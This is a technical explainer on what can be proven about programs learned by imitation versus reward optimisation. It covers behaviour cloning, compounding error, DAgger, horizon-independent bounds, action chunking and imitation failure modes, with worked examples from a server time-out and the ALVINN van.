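# What can be assured about programs learned by imitation and programs learned by optimising reward

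## Two ways to learn a program and what assurance asks of it

A learned program is a decision rule that training produces, instead of a programmer writing it line by line. It takes in what a system observes and returns what the system should do. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a policy. It may be a neural network's weights, a decision tree or a few lines of ordinary code. Such programs steer vehicles, pick news articles for web pages, manage machines in data centres and write text.

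Developers have two main ways to make a learned program. In imitation learning, they record how a demonstrator (a competent person, controller or program) behaves and train a new program to act the same way. In reinforcement learning, they write a function, called the reward, that scores what happens, and adjust the program until it scores well.

The choice between imitation and reward optimisation affects what anyone vouching for a program can show about it. The most they can hope to show directly is that an imitator stays close to its demonstrator, or that a reward optimiser scores well on the reward as written. Users want a program that does its job, and the gap between that and what the theory covers differs between the two methods.

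### One time-out, learned twice

*Programming by Rewards* (Natarajan, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2020) opens with a developer who must set a threshold, such as a time-out, before calling a database or a network service. There may be no single right value, because the best choice depends on the program's state, for example the length of its internal queues, and on the current load.

A version of this with invented numbers is small enough to follow by hand. A server forwards requests to a back-end machine and must decide how long to wait for each reply before retrying. If it retries too soon, it discards replies that were about to arrive, but if it waits too long, it leaves users stuck behind a request that will never finish. The only input is the queue length, $q$.

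Suppose an engineer has set the time-out by hand for a month, and a log holds each queue length with the value she picked: 2 seconds at a queue of 20, 2 seconds at 35, 5 seconds at 140, and so on. A learning algorithm looks for a rule that predicts her choice from $q$ and returns "if $q > 100$ then 5 seconds, else 2 seconds". This is behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning: supervised prediction with the demonstrator's action as the label. Given recorded pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ of situation and action, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

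$$\max_\pi \sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Imitation learning is broader than that. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as approximating an expert's policy from data about the expert's behaviour, which may record only the situations the expert passed through and not the actions. They also include methods that first infer what reward the expert seems to pursue. They note that an imitator is generally not meant to outperform its expert. For example, the server's training objective doesn't include latency, so if 5 seconds was a poor choice, the clone repeats it.

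Now discard the log and measure latency instead. The reward for each request is minus the time the user waited. The program observes $q$, sets a time-out and receives one number back. This makes it a contextual bandit: a learner that makes one decision per situation and sees the reward only of the action it took. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, single out this partial feedback as a main difficulty of the setting. A server that has always waited 2 seconds at short queues has no idea what 1 second would have done. It has to try, so the learner picks some actions at random and records the probability $p$ with which it picked each one. From $N$ such records of situation $x$, action $a$, reward $r$ and probability $p$, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the average reward of any rule $\pi$, including rules that have never run:

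$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,\frac{r_t}{p_t}.$$

If the server tried 1 second with probability 0.1, each measurement of that choice counts ten times, to make up for the times it tried something else. After enough requests, the learner might return a rule that nobody demonstrated, such as "if $q > 60$ then 3 seconds, else 1 second".

A real counterpart comes from Microsoft, which had to decide how many minutes its Azure cloud should wait for an unresponsive machine before acting. The standing policy was always to wait ten, so the logs showed which machines recovered in that time and when. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore calculate how much time any shorter wait would have wasted, and they estimated a 19% cut in wasted time. This estimate comes from old records rather than from a deployed rule. Repeating the calculation after deployment would be harder, because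 once a rule acts after three minutes, nobody learns whether the machine would have recovered in the fourth.

### When one decision changes the next

The bandit treatment assumes that one request's time-out does not affect the next queue length. This is doubtful for a busy server, since long waits keep requests in the queue, and the equivalent assumption for a vehicle is plainly false.

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a road-following network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted Chevrolet van. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau gave it a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a coarser laser range image and one unit carrying over the relative brightness of the road from the previous image. Its 45 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained the 1988 network on 1,200 simulated road pictures, each labelled with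 the curvature that would bring the van to the road's centre 7 metres ahead. This network did not copy a human driver, though people often cite ALVINN as the first system to drive that way. In Pomerleau's later *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drives for about five minutes while the network trains on the current image and the person's current steering.

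What the network sees next depends on how it has just steered. The usual mathematical model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states (where the van is, which way it points, what the road does ahead);
- a set of actions (the steering directions);
- transitions, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
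- a reward $r(s, a)$ for each step;
- a horizon $H$, the number of successive decisions in one run.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A camera image shows only part of the state, so the model fits ALVINN only approximately. The later network could process 25 images a second and drive at 20 miles per hour. At those rates a half-mile run takes 90 seconds, so $H$ is 2,250.

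ALVINN had no reward. To train it by reinforcement learning, a developer would have to supply one, perhaps minus the distance from the centre of the road, and then look for the policy with the highest expected total

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

This average is over the states that $\pi$ itself brings about, whereas the behaviour-cloning objective averages over the states the demonstrator brought about. When $H = 1$, the policy does not affect which states it encounters, and the Markov decision process reduces to a contextual bandit. The policy's states can differ greatly from the demonstrator's when $H = 2{,}250$.

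Pomerleau recognised that a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the network never sees how to get back there, even though it will sometimes stray when it drives for itself. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven steps to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering label for each of the 14 new images. He used geometry to add recoveries that the driver had never performed, because he knew the recorded behaviour was incomplete. Theorists have since derived bounds on how badly a plain clone can do without such help.

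### What stands in for a specification

In conventional software, someone writes a specification of what the program must do, and testers check the program against it. A learned program often has no specification, or has one that played no part in training, so something else determines what the program does.

For the cloned time-out, the specification is the engineer's log. A set of demonstrations specifies behaviour by example, so it doesn't specify what to do in cases it leaves out. If the log stops at a queue of 180, the cloned rule still returns 5 seconds at 400, but only because of the rule's shape. The engineer never approved that value. The log also includes her mistakes. Pomerleau's driver sometimes steered wrongly for a moment, so Pomerleau replaced part of the training set at random to keep such errors from accumulating. Coverage matters as much as correctness. When the simulated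 training roads were less curved than the test road, the network failed on sharp bends, even though every training label was correct.

For the time-out learned from latency, the specification is the reward function and the training environment. In Natarajan and colleagues' framework, a developer specifies the input features and a reward function that the learning system can run but not look inside, and the system returns a short if-then-else program. If the reward function averages latency only over requests that finish, a very short time-out scores well because the slow requests drop out of the average, and the program satisfies its specification while users get errors. The environment is easier to forget. If training ran on a test cluster that never had more than 50 requests waiting, the reward function never scored a decision made with 400 waiting requests, and the learned rule is as much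 a guess there as the clone is.

It helps to check the reward against another measure. Agarwal and colleagues rewarded a program for clicks on the MSN news site and also tracked the number of sessions per user and their length, neither of which suffered. This is decent evidence that clicks were a fair stand-in for the real goal there, and the reward alone could not have provided it.

### Claims, and three sorts of support for them

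*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), an international standard on assurance, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within limits, with a limit on the uncertainty about that, for a given duration and under stated conditions. An assessor could not use a statement like "The server responds quickly", because there is no way to settle whether it is true.

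In practice, an assurance claim has a property, operating conditions (including how long the claim applies) and a level of confidence. For example, we might be 95% confident that, on the present hardware, with queues of up to 500 requests and until the next release, the server will finish at least 99% of requests within 8 seconds. People often confuse the 99%, which is part of the property, with the 95%, which is how sure the evidence makes us.

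Evidence for a claim like this can come from a theorem about the learning algorithm. For the estimator in the server example, Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimates for all candidate rules are simultaneously within some margin of their true values. The margin shrinks as records accumulate and grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The bound assumes that situations and rewards come from fixed distributions, that the log records the true probability of each action, and that every action had some minimum chance of selection. Other theorems limit how much worse an imitator performs than its demonstrator, or limit a learner's regret, which is the reward it loses against the best available rule. All of these theorems hold before anyone has seen the finished program, but they can't be used to determine what it does at a queue of 400.

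A proof about the finished program starts from the rule itself, regardless of how the rule was produced. "If $q > 60$ then 3 seconds, else 1 second" has two branches, so the time-out never exceeds 3 seconds for any queue length. If one branch were the formula $1 + 0.01q$, the same inspection would show that the formula exceeds 10 seconds when $q$ exceeds 900. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse this way. The proof also covers only the time-out, while latency depends on everything behind the time-out as well. Proving the 8-second claim would require a trustworthy model of the back-end machine.

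Pomerleau reported that, in tests on new simulated images, the 1988 network came within two output units of the correct steering direction about 90% of the time. He also reported that it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second, on sunny autumn days. In the image tests, the network's mistakes could not affect the next image. The drive was a closed-loop test, in which the program's own actions determine what it sees next, so it bears more directly on whether the van stays on the road. But it covers only one path in one kind of weather. Anyone writing an assurance case, the structured argument that links evidence to a claim, has to state which claim each result supports.

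### Programs that go on learning

So far we have assumed that the program doesn't change after training. Developers often do freeze a program's parameters after training, then test and release it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, separates execution from training in this way and treats newly trained weights as candidates that need validation before release. A frozen program can still behave differently from one moment to the next, because new observations and stored memories change its inputs. Its rule is fixed, so a proof about the rule stays true, but the world can stop meeting the proof's stated conditions.

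Other programs have no final version. The MSN system put a new model into service every five minutes and, according to Agarwal and colleagues, explored by making about 33% of its decisions at random. They did this because breaking news can shift readers' interests all at once, and a model trained yesterday would not reflect the change. But a test of one model is weak evidence about the model that replaces it five minutes later, so a claim about such a system has to rest on something that holds for every model the learner could produce. At MSN, editors selected the candidate articles, so even a random pick came from a vetted list. A server that may only choose among 1, 2, 3 and 5 seconds has the same kind of protection, and its developers could prove that limit once and keep it through every update.

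### Language models go through both

Modern language models usually learn both by imitation and by optimising reward. After pre-training a model on large amounts of text, developers commonly apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on prompts paired with good responses, and then reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as imitation of expert behaviour, closely related to behaviour cloning, and reports that developers usually apply the two stages one after the other. Recent models such as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also put supervised fine-tuning first. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and search in which fine-tuning establishes the modes of response and reinforcement learning then improves performance in areas such as mathematics and code.

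These objectives have the same form as the server's. In *Select and Improve* (2026), fine-tuning maximises $\sum \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over recorded prompts $x$ and responses $y$, while reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of $R(x, y)$, a reward of 0 or 1 for the correctness or quality of a response the model generates. Reinforcement learning is a contextual bandit problem if the whole response is treated as a single action, but if each word or word-fragment is an action, it is a sequential problem with a long horizon, in which an early mistake becomes part of the model's later input.

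Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are more alike than their names suggest. Jiang and colleagues show that the fine-tuning update equals a reinforcement-learning update in which the reward is $1/\pi(y \mid x)$ for reproducing the recorded response exactly and zero for any other response, however good. This equivalence does not make the two stages equally easy to vouch for, because fine-tuning uses responses that somebody collected and can inspect, while reinforcement learning applies a scoring rule to responses that did not exist before training. If a model has been fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning, any claim about its closeness to the demonstrations must still hold after the second stage.

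## What imitation guarantees

To check how well a program imitates, a developer can hold some recorded situations back from training and measure the rate $\varepsilon$ at which the program's choices differ from the demonstrator's. Even a low rate, such as $\varepsilon = 0.001$, applies only to the kinds of situations the demonstrator encountered. Much of the theory of imitation is about how much worse than the demonstrator a program with a given $\varepsilon$ can perform in situations that its own choices bring about.

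### How a small error grows

Ross and Bagnell gave the classical answer in 2010, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates it. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same state. The argument compares two runs.

1. Start the demonstrator and the clone in the same state with the same luck, so that they pass through the same states for as long as they choose the same actions.
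2. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the clone would choose differently at step $h$ of the demonstrator's run. The average of $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_H$ is $\varepsilon$.
3. The runs can separate only where the clone chooses differently, and up to that step both are in the demonstrator's states. So they first separate at step $h$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_h$.
4. After that, the clone could be anywhere. Assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 on each of the remaining $H-h+1$ steps.

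Adding this up over all steps gives

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h\,(H-h+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h \;=\; \varepsilon H^2,$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the demonstrator, $\hat\pi$ is the clone and $J$ is the expected total reward (minus the cost). With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the bound is 10 units of cost out of a possible 100. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the middle sum gives about 5, but this still roughly quadruples whenever the horizon doubles.

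Ross and Bagnell found a problem with three states in which the loss does grow as the worst case in step 4 allows. To see why, suppose a van drives beside a ditch, and each step in the ditch adds 1 to the loss while each step on the road adds nothing. The demonstrator never went into the ditch, so the clone has no example of how to get out. If the clone slips in with probability 0.001 at each step and stays there, its expected loss over 100 steps is about 4.9. The expected loss would be only 0.1 if each mistake affected just the step on which it happened, and the increase is called compounding error.

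For the half-mile ALVINN run with 2,250 decisions, $\varepsilon H^2$ is over 5,000, which is more than the largest cost the run could have, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound would fall below one unit only if the clone differed from the driver less than once in five million decisions.

### Asking the demonstrator again

The quadratic bound comes from having no data on the states that the clone reaches by itself. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects that data:

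1. Train a program on the demonstrator's recorded runs.
2. Let the program act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and go back to step 2.

Over the rounds, this gives a program with a low error rate $\varepsilon'$ on its own states. To see what that is worth, let $Q^\star_h(s,a)$ be the expected remaining reward if the program takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, splits the total loss into single mistakes:

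$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q^\star_h(s_h, \pi^\star(s_h)) - Q^\star_h(s_h, \hat\pi(s_h))\big].$$

The average is over the states the program itself visits. Each term is zero where the program agrees with the demonstrator and at most $\mu$ elsewhere. Here $\mu$ is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator then takes over. The total is therefore at most $\mu\,\varepsilon' H$.

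The bound is linear in $H$ only if $\mu$ stays small as the horizon grows, a condition theorists call recoverability. If the demonstrator can steer out of the ditch while losing only 2 units, then $\varepsilon' = 0.001$ and $H = 100$ give a bound of 0.2 units instead of 10. If nobody can get out, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, which makes the bound quadratic again.

DAgger also needs a demonstrator who can answer questions. The engineer from the time-out example could say what she would set at a queue of 400, even though her log doesn't show it. Answering is harder for drivers, who would have to give the right steering angle for pictures from a drive they didn't control. Each round also requires running an unfinished program, which may be unacceptable on a real road.

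### Counting whole runs instead of steps

For many years, theorists attributed the gap between $H^2$ and $H$ to the learner being unable to query the expert. Foster and colleagues showed that a plain clone can often avoid this gap without queries. They analyse the logarithmic loss, the objective used to train the engineer's clone, and compare whole runs rather than single decisions.

The idea is easiest to follow when every candidate program gives one definite action in each state, the demonstrator is one of the candidates, and training returns a candidate that matches every recorded action. Take a candidate that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a run with probability $p$. It matches all $n$ recorded runs with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. If there are $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this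 equal to a small $\delta$ gives

$$p = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

and $H$ does not appear. Two runs coincide until the first departure, so $p$ is the same whether we count departures on the demonstrator's runs or on the program's. This is how the argument gets around distribution shift. If a run's total reward ranges from 0 to $R$, each departure costs at most $R$, and the loss is at most $Rp$. When every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows linearly, without any questions to the demonstrator.

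Their general theorem also covers programs that choose at random. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $P^\pi$ is the probability distribution over complete runs when $\pi$ is in control, where a run includes every state and action from start to finish. $\Pi$ is the set of candidate programs and $|\Pi|$ is its size. The number of complete recorded runs, not decisions, is $n$, and $\delta$ is the chance that the recordings are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The logarithm is natural. The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_\tau (\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)})^2$ for distributions $P$ and $Q$ over runs $\tau$. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no run in common. Some authors define the squared distance as half this sum, which would halve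 the right-hand side too.

With a million candidates, $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 recorded runs, $\log(10^8)$ is about 18.4 and the bound on $D_H^2$ is about 0.0037. If a disastrous event has probability $p$ under the demonstrator and $q$ under the imitator, then $\sqrt{q} \le \sqrt{p} + D_H$. When the disaster happens in one in a million of the demonstrator's runs, this gives $q \le (0.001 + 0.061)^2$, or about 0.4%. So the theorem allows the imitator to cause the disaster nearly four thousand times as often as the demonstrator does. Ten thousand runs can therefore support a decent claim about average performance but not about rare accidents. Lowering the limit on $q$ to $4 \cdot 10^{-6}$ takes about 37 million demonstrations.

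The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is in $\Pi$, a condition called realizability. If the engineer also looked at the clock when she chose a time-out, no rule based on queue length alone can match her. The bound then no longer applies in this form, and the loss can again depend on the horizon.

Using the same rule for every decision also matters. If each step has its own rule, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$ and the loss is again quadratic in $H$, though DAgger still helps. For a single shared rule, Foster and colleagues prove that every imitation method has a loss of at least order $H/n$ on some problem, even if it can question the demonstrator and mistakes are easy to repair.

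Demonstrators who vary their choices, as people do, are harder to copy. The loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs. The number of runs needed can again grow with $H^2$.

Counting candidates works better for short rules than for neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit weights can take $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ forms. The natural logarithm of that is about 11 million, so the bound stays above its trivial value of 2 until the developer has recorded about that many runs. Foster and colleagues also give versions of the bound for infinite classes, but for a linear rule the number of parameters replaces $\log|\Pi|$, so large models still need a lot of data.

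Their experiments are more encouraging than these figures. They cloned programs trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated walker and play an Atari game, and they rescaled the reward so that its total did not depend on the horizon $H$. As the runs got longer, the clones' losses stayed flat for the walker and fell slightly for the game. This supports the prediction that the loss does not depend on $H$, but it doesn't tighten the numerical bound.

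### When actions are continuous

A time-out chosen from four values and the next word of a text are discrete actions, but a steering angle is a real number. A clone that has learned a steering rule to within a hundredth of a degree still almost never gives exactly the driver's angle, so it departs from the driver on practically every run. When both are deterministic, the Hellinger distance between their runs is close to its maximum, however well the clone steers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this precise with a simple learning problem. From $n$ noiseless samples of a function with limited slope, a learner can estimate the function's values to within about $1/n$ and still expect to miss the exact value every time.

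Developers therefore have to measure closeness by the distance between the program's actions and the demonstrator's. Simchowitz and colleagues ask how a small average distance on the demonstrator's states relates to how well the program performs in use, and they deliberately choose a setting that looks easy. The system is stable, so the effect of any push dies away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the demonstrator does. The demonstrator's rule is smooth and deterministic.

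Even so, they construct tasks on which the cost in use is, up to a ceiling, at least of order $1.05^H$ times the error that a good learner can reach on the demonstrator's states. This factor is about 130 for $H = 100$ and about 17,000 for $H = 200$. A deviation of 1 millimetre growing 5% a step reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't determine from the recordings which world it is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds, but it wouldn't imitate either demonstrator. If the learner does imitate, its small errors compound in at least one of the worlds.

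This bound is for the worst case over a family of tasks, so it doesn't mean every clone of a continuous controller will fail. It assumes the learner doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise in the environment after receiving the recordings. It also assumes the learned program is smooth, has no memory of earlier states, and adds the same random noise (if any) in every state. Under these assumptions, the bound applies however the program was trained, even if an offline reinforcement learner has the same recordings and knows the cost function.

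In principle, a learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only programs that keep the system stable. The problem is worse if the system may be unstable when left alone, because Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method using only the demonstrator's recordings can then avoid exponential growth on every task, whatever kind of program it returns.

In simulations of one of the paper's hard but stable systems, a plain clone drifted badly. Sending no control signal caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and sending no signal eventually did better than every learned program tested.

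### Chunks, noise and richer programs

Each remedy breaks one of the conditions of the lower bound. Action chunking breaks the condition that the program reacts to the current state at every step. The program instead observes the state once, predicts the next $\ell$ actions, and carries them all out before observing again. In a stable system, this gives errors time to fade.

A rough calculation shows why fairly short chunks can be enough. Suppose a bad reaction could multiply a deviation by 4, and the system left alone shrinks it by 10% a step. One look followed by $\ell$ steps then multiplies the deviation by about $4 \times 0.9^{\ell}$, which is below 1 once $\ell$ reaches 14. If a bad reaction could multiply the deviation by 8, it would take 20 steps to bring the result below 1.

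*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that once action chunks exceed a length that grows only logarithmically with the system's constants, the squared distance from the demonstrator's path is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrator's states. That constant does not depend on the horizon. The program must be able to stabilise some system, though not necessarily the real one, and the real system must be stable when left alone. Robot arms can often meet the second condition because the learned program only sets target positions and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them. The theorem does not cover a program that predicts a long chunk but carries out only its first action.

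When the system is not stable by itself, the data has to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the system executes them, but record the actions the demonstrator intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the demonstrator's next actions show how to get back. Pomerleau used geometry to construct such recoveries for ALVINN, whereas here the demonstrator performs them. The noise also pushes the system furthest in the directions where the dynamics magnify errors, which is where a clone most needs examples.

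The developer collects all this data once, before training, and never has to ask the demonstrator about the program's own states. But the demonstrator must be able to recover from the noise, and both its rule and the dynamics must be smooth. Some runs should have no noise, because noisy runs drift away from the normal path, and a program trained only on them can keep an error that more data won't remove. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than plain noise because the half-trained programs it relied on moved so badly.

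Richer kinds of program also help. A diffusion policy, for example, produces an action by gradually refining random noise, so its randomness can differ from state to state. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy drifted less than the plain clone, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further. But they also prove that on some tasks, a broad class of smooth, memoryless random programs still has either errors that grow exponentially or an error in use that shrinks more slowly with extra data than the error on the demonstrator's states.

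A more reassuring result is that plain cloning has only limited compounding error if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. So a developer who can't change the program may still be able to limit the error by improving the recordings.

### Why chunking works in practice

Nearly all large robot-learning systems now use action chunking, which is usually justified on the grounds that making fewer decisions shortens the horizon. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation using delayed programs, which keep the horizon the same by choosing a new action at every step, but base each action on an observation from several steps earlier. If chunking helped by reducing the number of decisions, delay alone should not help.

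On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed programs did better than the chunked ones. On some tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues then took a program trained on chunks and picked a random delay at each step, which made it perform almost as well as chunking. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts with the best chunk length or delay.

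| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |

They attribute these results to a combination of effects, one of which is human hesitation. When people opened a drawer in the simulation, they paused at the handle before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a program given only the current observation can't determine whether to wait or pull. An earlier observation helps because it shows how long ago the hand arrived. Across Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current one did.

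Older observations also contain less of the program's own accumulated error. In the worst case that Lazzati and colleagues analyse, the loss of a one-step program can grow with the horizon $H$ as $2^H$. Chunks or delays of $k$ steps reduce the growth to $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, this lowers the factor from about $10^{30}$ to about $3 \times 10^{10}$, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues get a bound that doesn't depend on the horizon because they also assume that the uncontrolled system is stable.

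The remaining effect resembles averaging several predictors. A chunked program learns to predict the same action from many delays. Each delay gives a slightly different predictor, and using all of them makes the program more robust. Lazzati and colleagues checked this by training several programs and combining them, which raised success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%.

Random delays also matched or beat chunking on a real robot arm in three kitchen-style tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 50 attempts for each result. These tests ran at 15 decisions a second. At 50 to 60 a second, delays could no longer replace chunking, possibly because people change their actions much more slowly than that. A chunked program's success on a benchmark therefore doesn't confirm that the system meets the stability condition in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because the program may be succeeding by coping with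 human pauses.

### Stopping when the environment changes

So far, the clone has worked in the same environment where the demonstrator was recorded. If the dynamics change, even unlimited recordings may not show what to do in the new states. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) lets the program stop before it acts.

Their method, SeqRejectron, needs two sets of recordings. One contains the demonstrator's states and actions in the old environment, and the other contains only its states in the new one. Dashcam footage from a new city would be an example of the second kind, since it shows where good drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. For a deterministic demonstrator, the method then works as follows:

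1. Keep every candidate program that matches all the recorded actions from the old environment, and choose one of them to run.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of other surviving candidates as validators.
3. Run the chosen program for as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The demonstrator is one of the surviving candidates, but nobody knows which. At least one validator therefore has to disagree with the running program no later than any rival candidate would. A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. If $K$ validators and one rival are drawn independently from the same pool, the rival is strictly the first to disagree with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, because each of the $K+1$ is equally likely to be first. Goel and colleagues use game theory to derive from this a way of choosing validators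 that works against every rival. The number of validators depends on the failure rate the developer will accept, and not on the horizon or the number of candidates.

The program is guaranteed to stop rarely in the old environment, and in the new one its cost is guaranteed to be little more than the demonstrator's up to the point where it stops. Up to logarithmic factors, both limits shrink as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate programs and $n$ is the number of recordings of each kind. For a million candidates, $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 recordings of each kind, the program may stop on up to 20% of runs in the old environment, and its excess cost in the new one may be up to 81% of the maximum. With a million recordings of each kind, these limits fall to 1.8% and 7.7%.

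Goel and colleagues trained a simulated moon lander without wind, then exposed it to wind and a stronger initial push. They used 30 recordings of each kind and a simpler rule for picking three validators. With a suitable threshold, the lander almost never handed over control in calm conditions but often did in wind. This is good evidence for the idea, but the theorem doesn't cover the simpler rule.

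The changes in dynamics can be arbitrary, but somebody must have recorded the demonstrator in the new environment beforehand, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes first met in deployment. There is also no useful limit on how often the program will stop in the new environment unless the change is small. The basic guarantee ignores what happens after stopping, which matters a great deal for a car at speed. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse handing control back to the demonstrator, and bound the total loss over the whole run, including any trouble the program has left for the demonstrator.

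### Close to the demonstrator, good or bad

None of these theorems assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task. Foster and colleagues allow $\pi^\star$ to be any policy, and every bound limits a difference from it. A clone that satisfies the whole-run bound will therefore show any habit that appears in the demonstrator's runs at a similar rate. If a driver habitually speeds, so will the clone. The bound also limits how often the clone runs red lights if the driver never does, even though nobody wrote a rule or a reward about red lights.

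A claim about the imitator therefore needs separate evidence about the demonstrator. Even a proof that the demonstrator is safe doesn't transfer automatically, so developers who copy a verified controller have to verify the copy. Suppose an assessor wants to claim, with 99% confidence over the training sample, that at most 1% of an imitator's runs end in an accident. If the demonstrator has an accident in one run in 1,000 and the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.0037, the upper limit on the imitator's accident rate is about 0.85% and the claim holds. If the demonstrator has accidents in two runs in 1,000, the limit rises to 1.1% and the same training data no longer supports the claim.

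## How imitated programs fail

A clone can imitate its demonstrator closely and still do the job badly, because the demonstrator did it badly. It can also match nearly every recorded action by relying on a pattern that no longer holds once the clone is in control. These failures have different causes, and more recordings fix only some of them.

### Copied mistakes

Suppose that 60% of the recorded drivers speed up at amber lights and 40% brake, in situations that look identical to the program. The behaviour-cloning objective is highest when the program gives speeding up a probability of 0.6. If the program draws its actions at random from these probabilities, it speeds up at 60% of amber lights, as the drivers did. If it always takes the most probable action, it speeds up at all of them. If only 40% of the drivers had sped up, a program following that same rule would never speed up at amber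 lights.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imperfect experts can pass on their errors, particularly in edge cases. This is probably because a rare situation has few good recordings to offset a bad one. Some of the methods they survey adjust the expert's influence during training according to how reliable its data seems, but the developer needs a way to judge that reliability.

Even a harmless habit can cause trouble, like the pauses at the drawer handle in the demonstrations that Lazzati and colleagues studied.

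Testing the clone on held-out recordings won't reveal a copied mistake, because those recordings contain it too. A developer has to score both the demonstrators and the clone on the task itself. If they fail in the same places at similar rates, the fault is probably in the demonstrations, and more recordings of the same people won't help.

### Two good actions and a bad average

A driver who meets a tree in the middle of a clearing can pass it on either side. Suppose half the recordings show the driver steering 10 degrees left and half show 10 degrees right, and a developer trains a program to output a single angle $a$ with the smallest squared error. Counting left as negative, the expected error is

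$$\tfrac12(a+10)^2+\tfrac12(a-10)^2 = a^2+100,$$

which is smallest at $a=0$, so the program drives into the tree. Always steering left would be safe, but its expected error is 200, twice as large. Squared error always favours the average of the recorded actions, whether or not anyone could safely take that action.

A program can avoid this by giving a probability to each of many steering directions, with one peak on the left and another on the right. It must then keep to one side. If it draws a new direction at every step while still heading for the tree, it has only a 1 in 16 chance of picking the same side five times in a row.

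*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it either way. The diffusion program learned both routes and kept to one in each attempt. Two older methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either. Developers can check for averaging by plotting the recorded actions from nearly identical situations and seeing whether they form two clusters with the program's choice between them.

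### Where the recordings are thin

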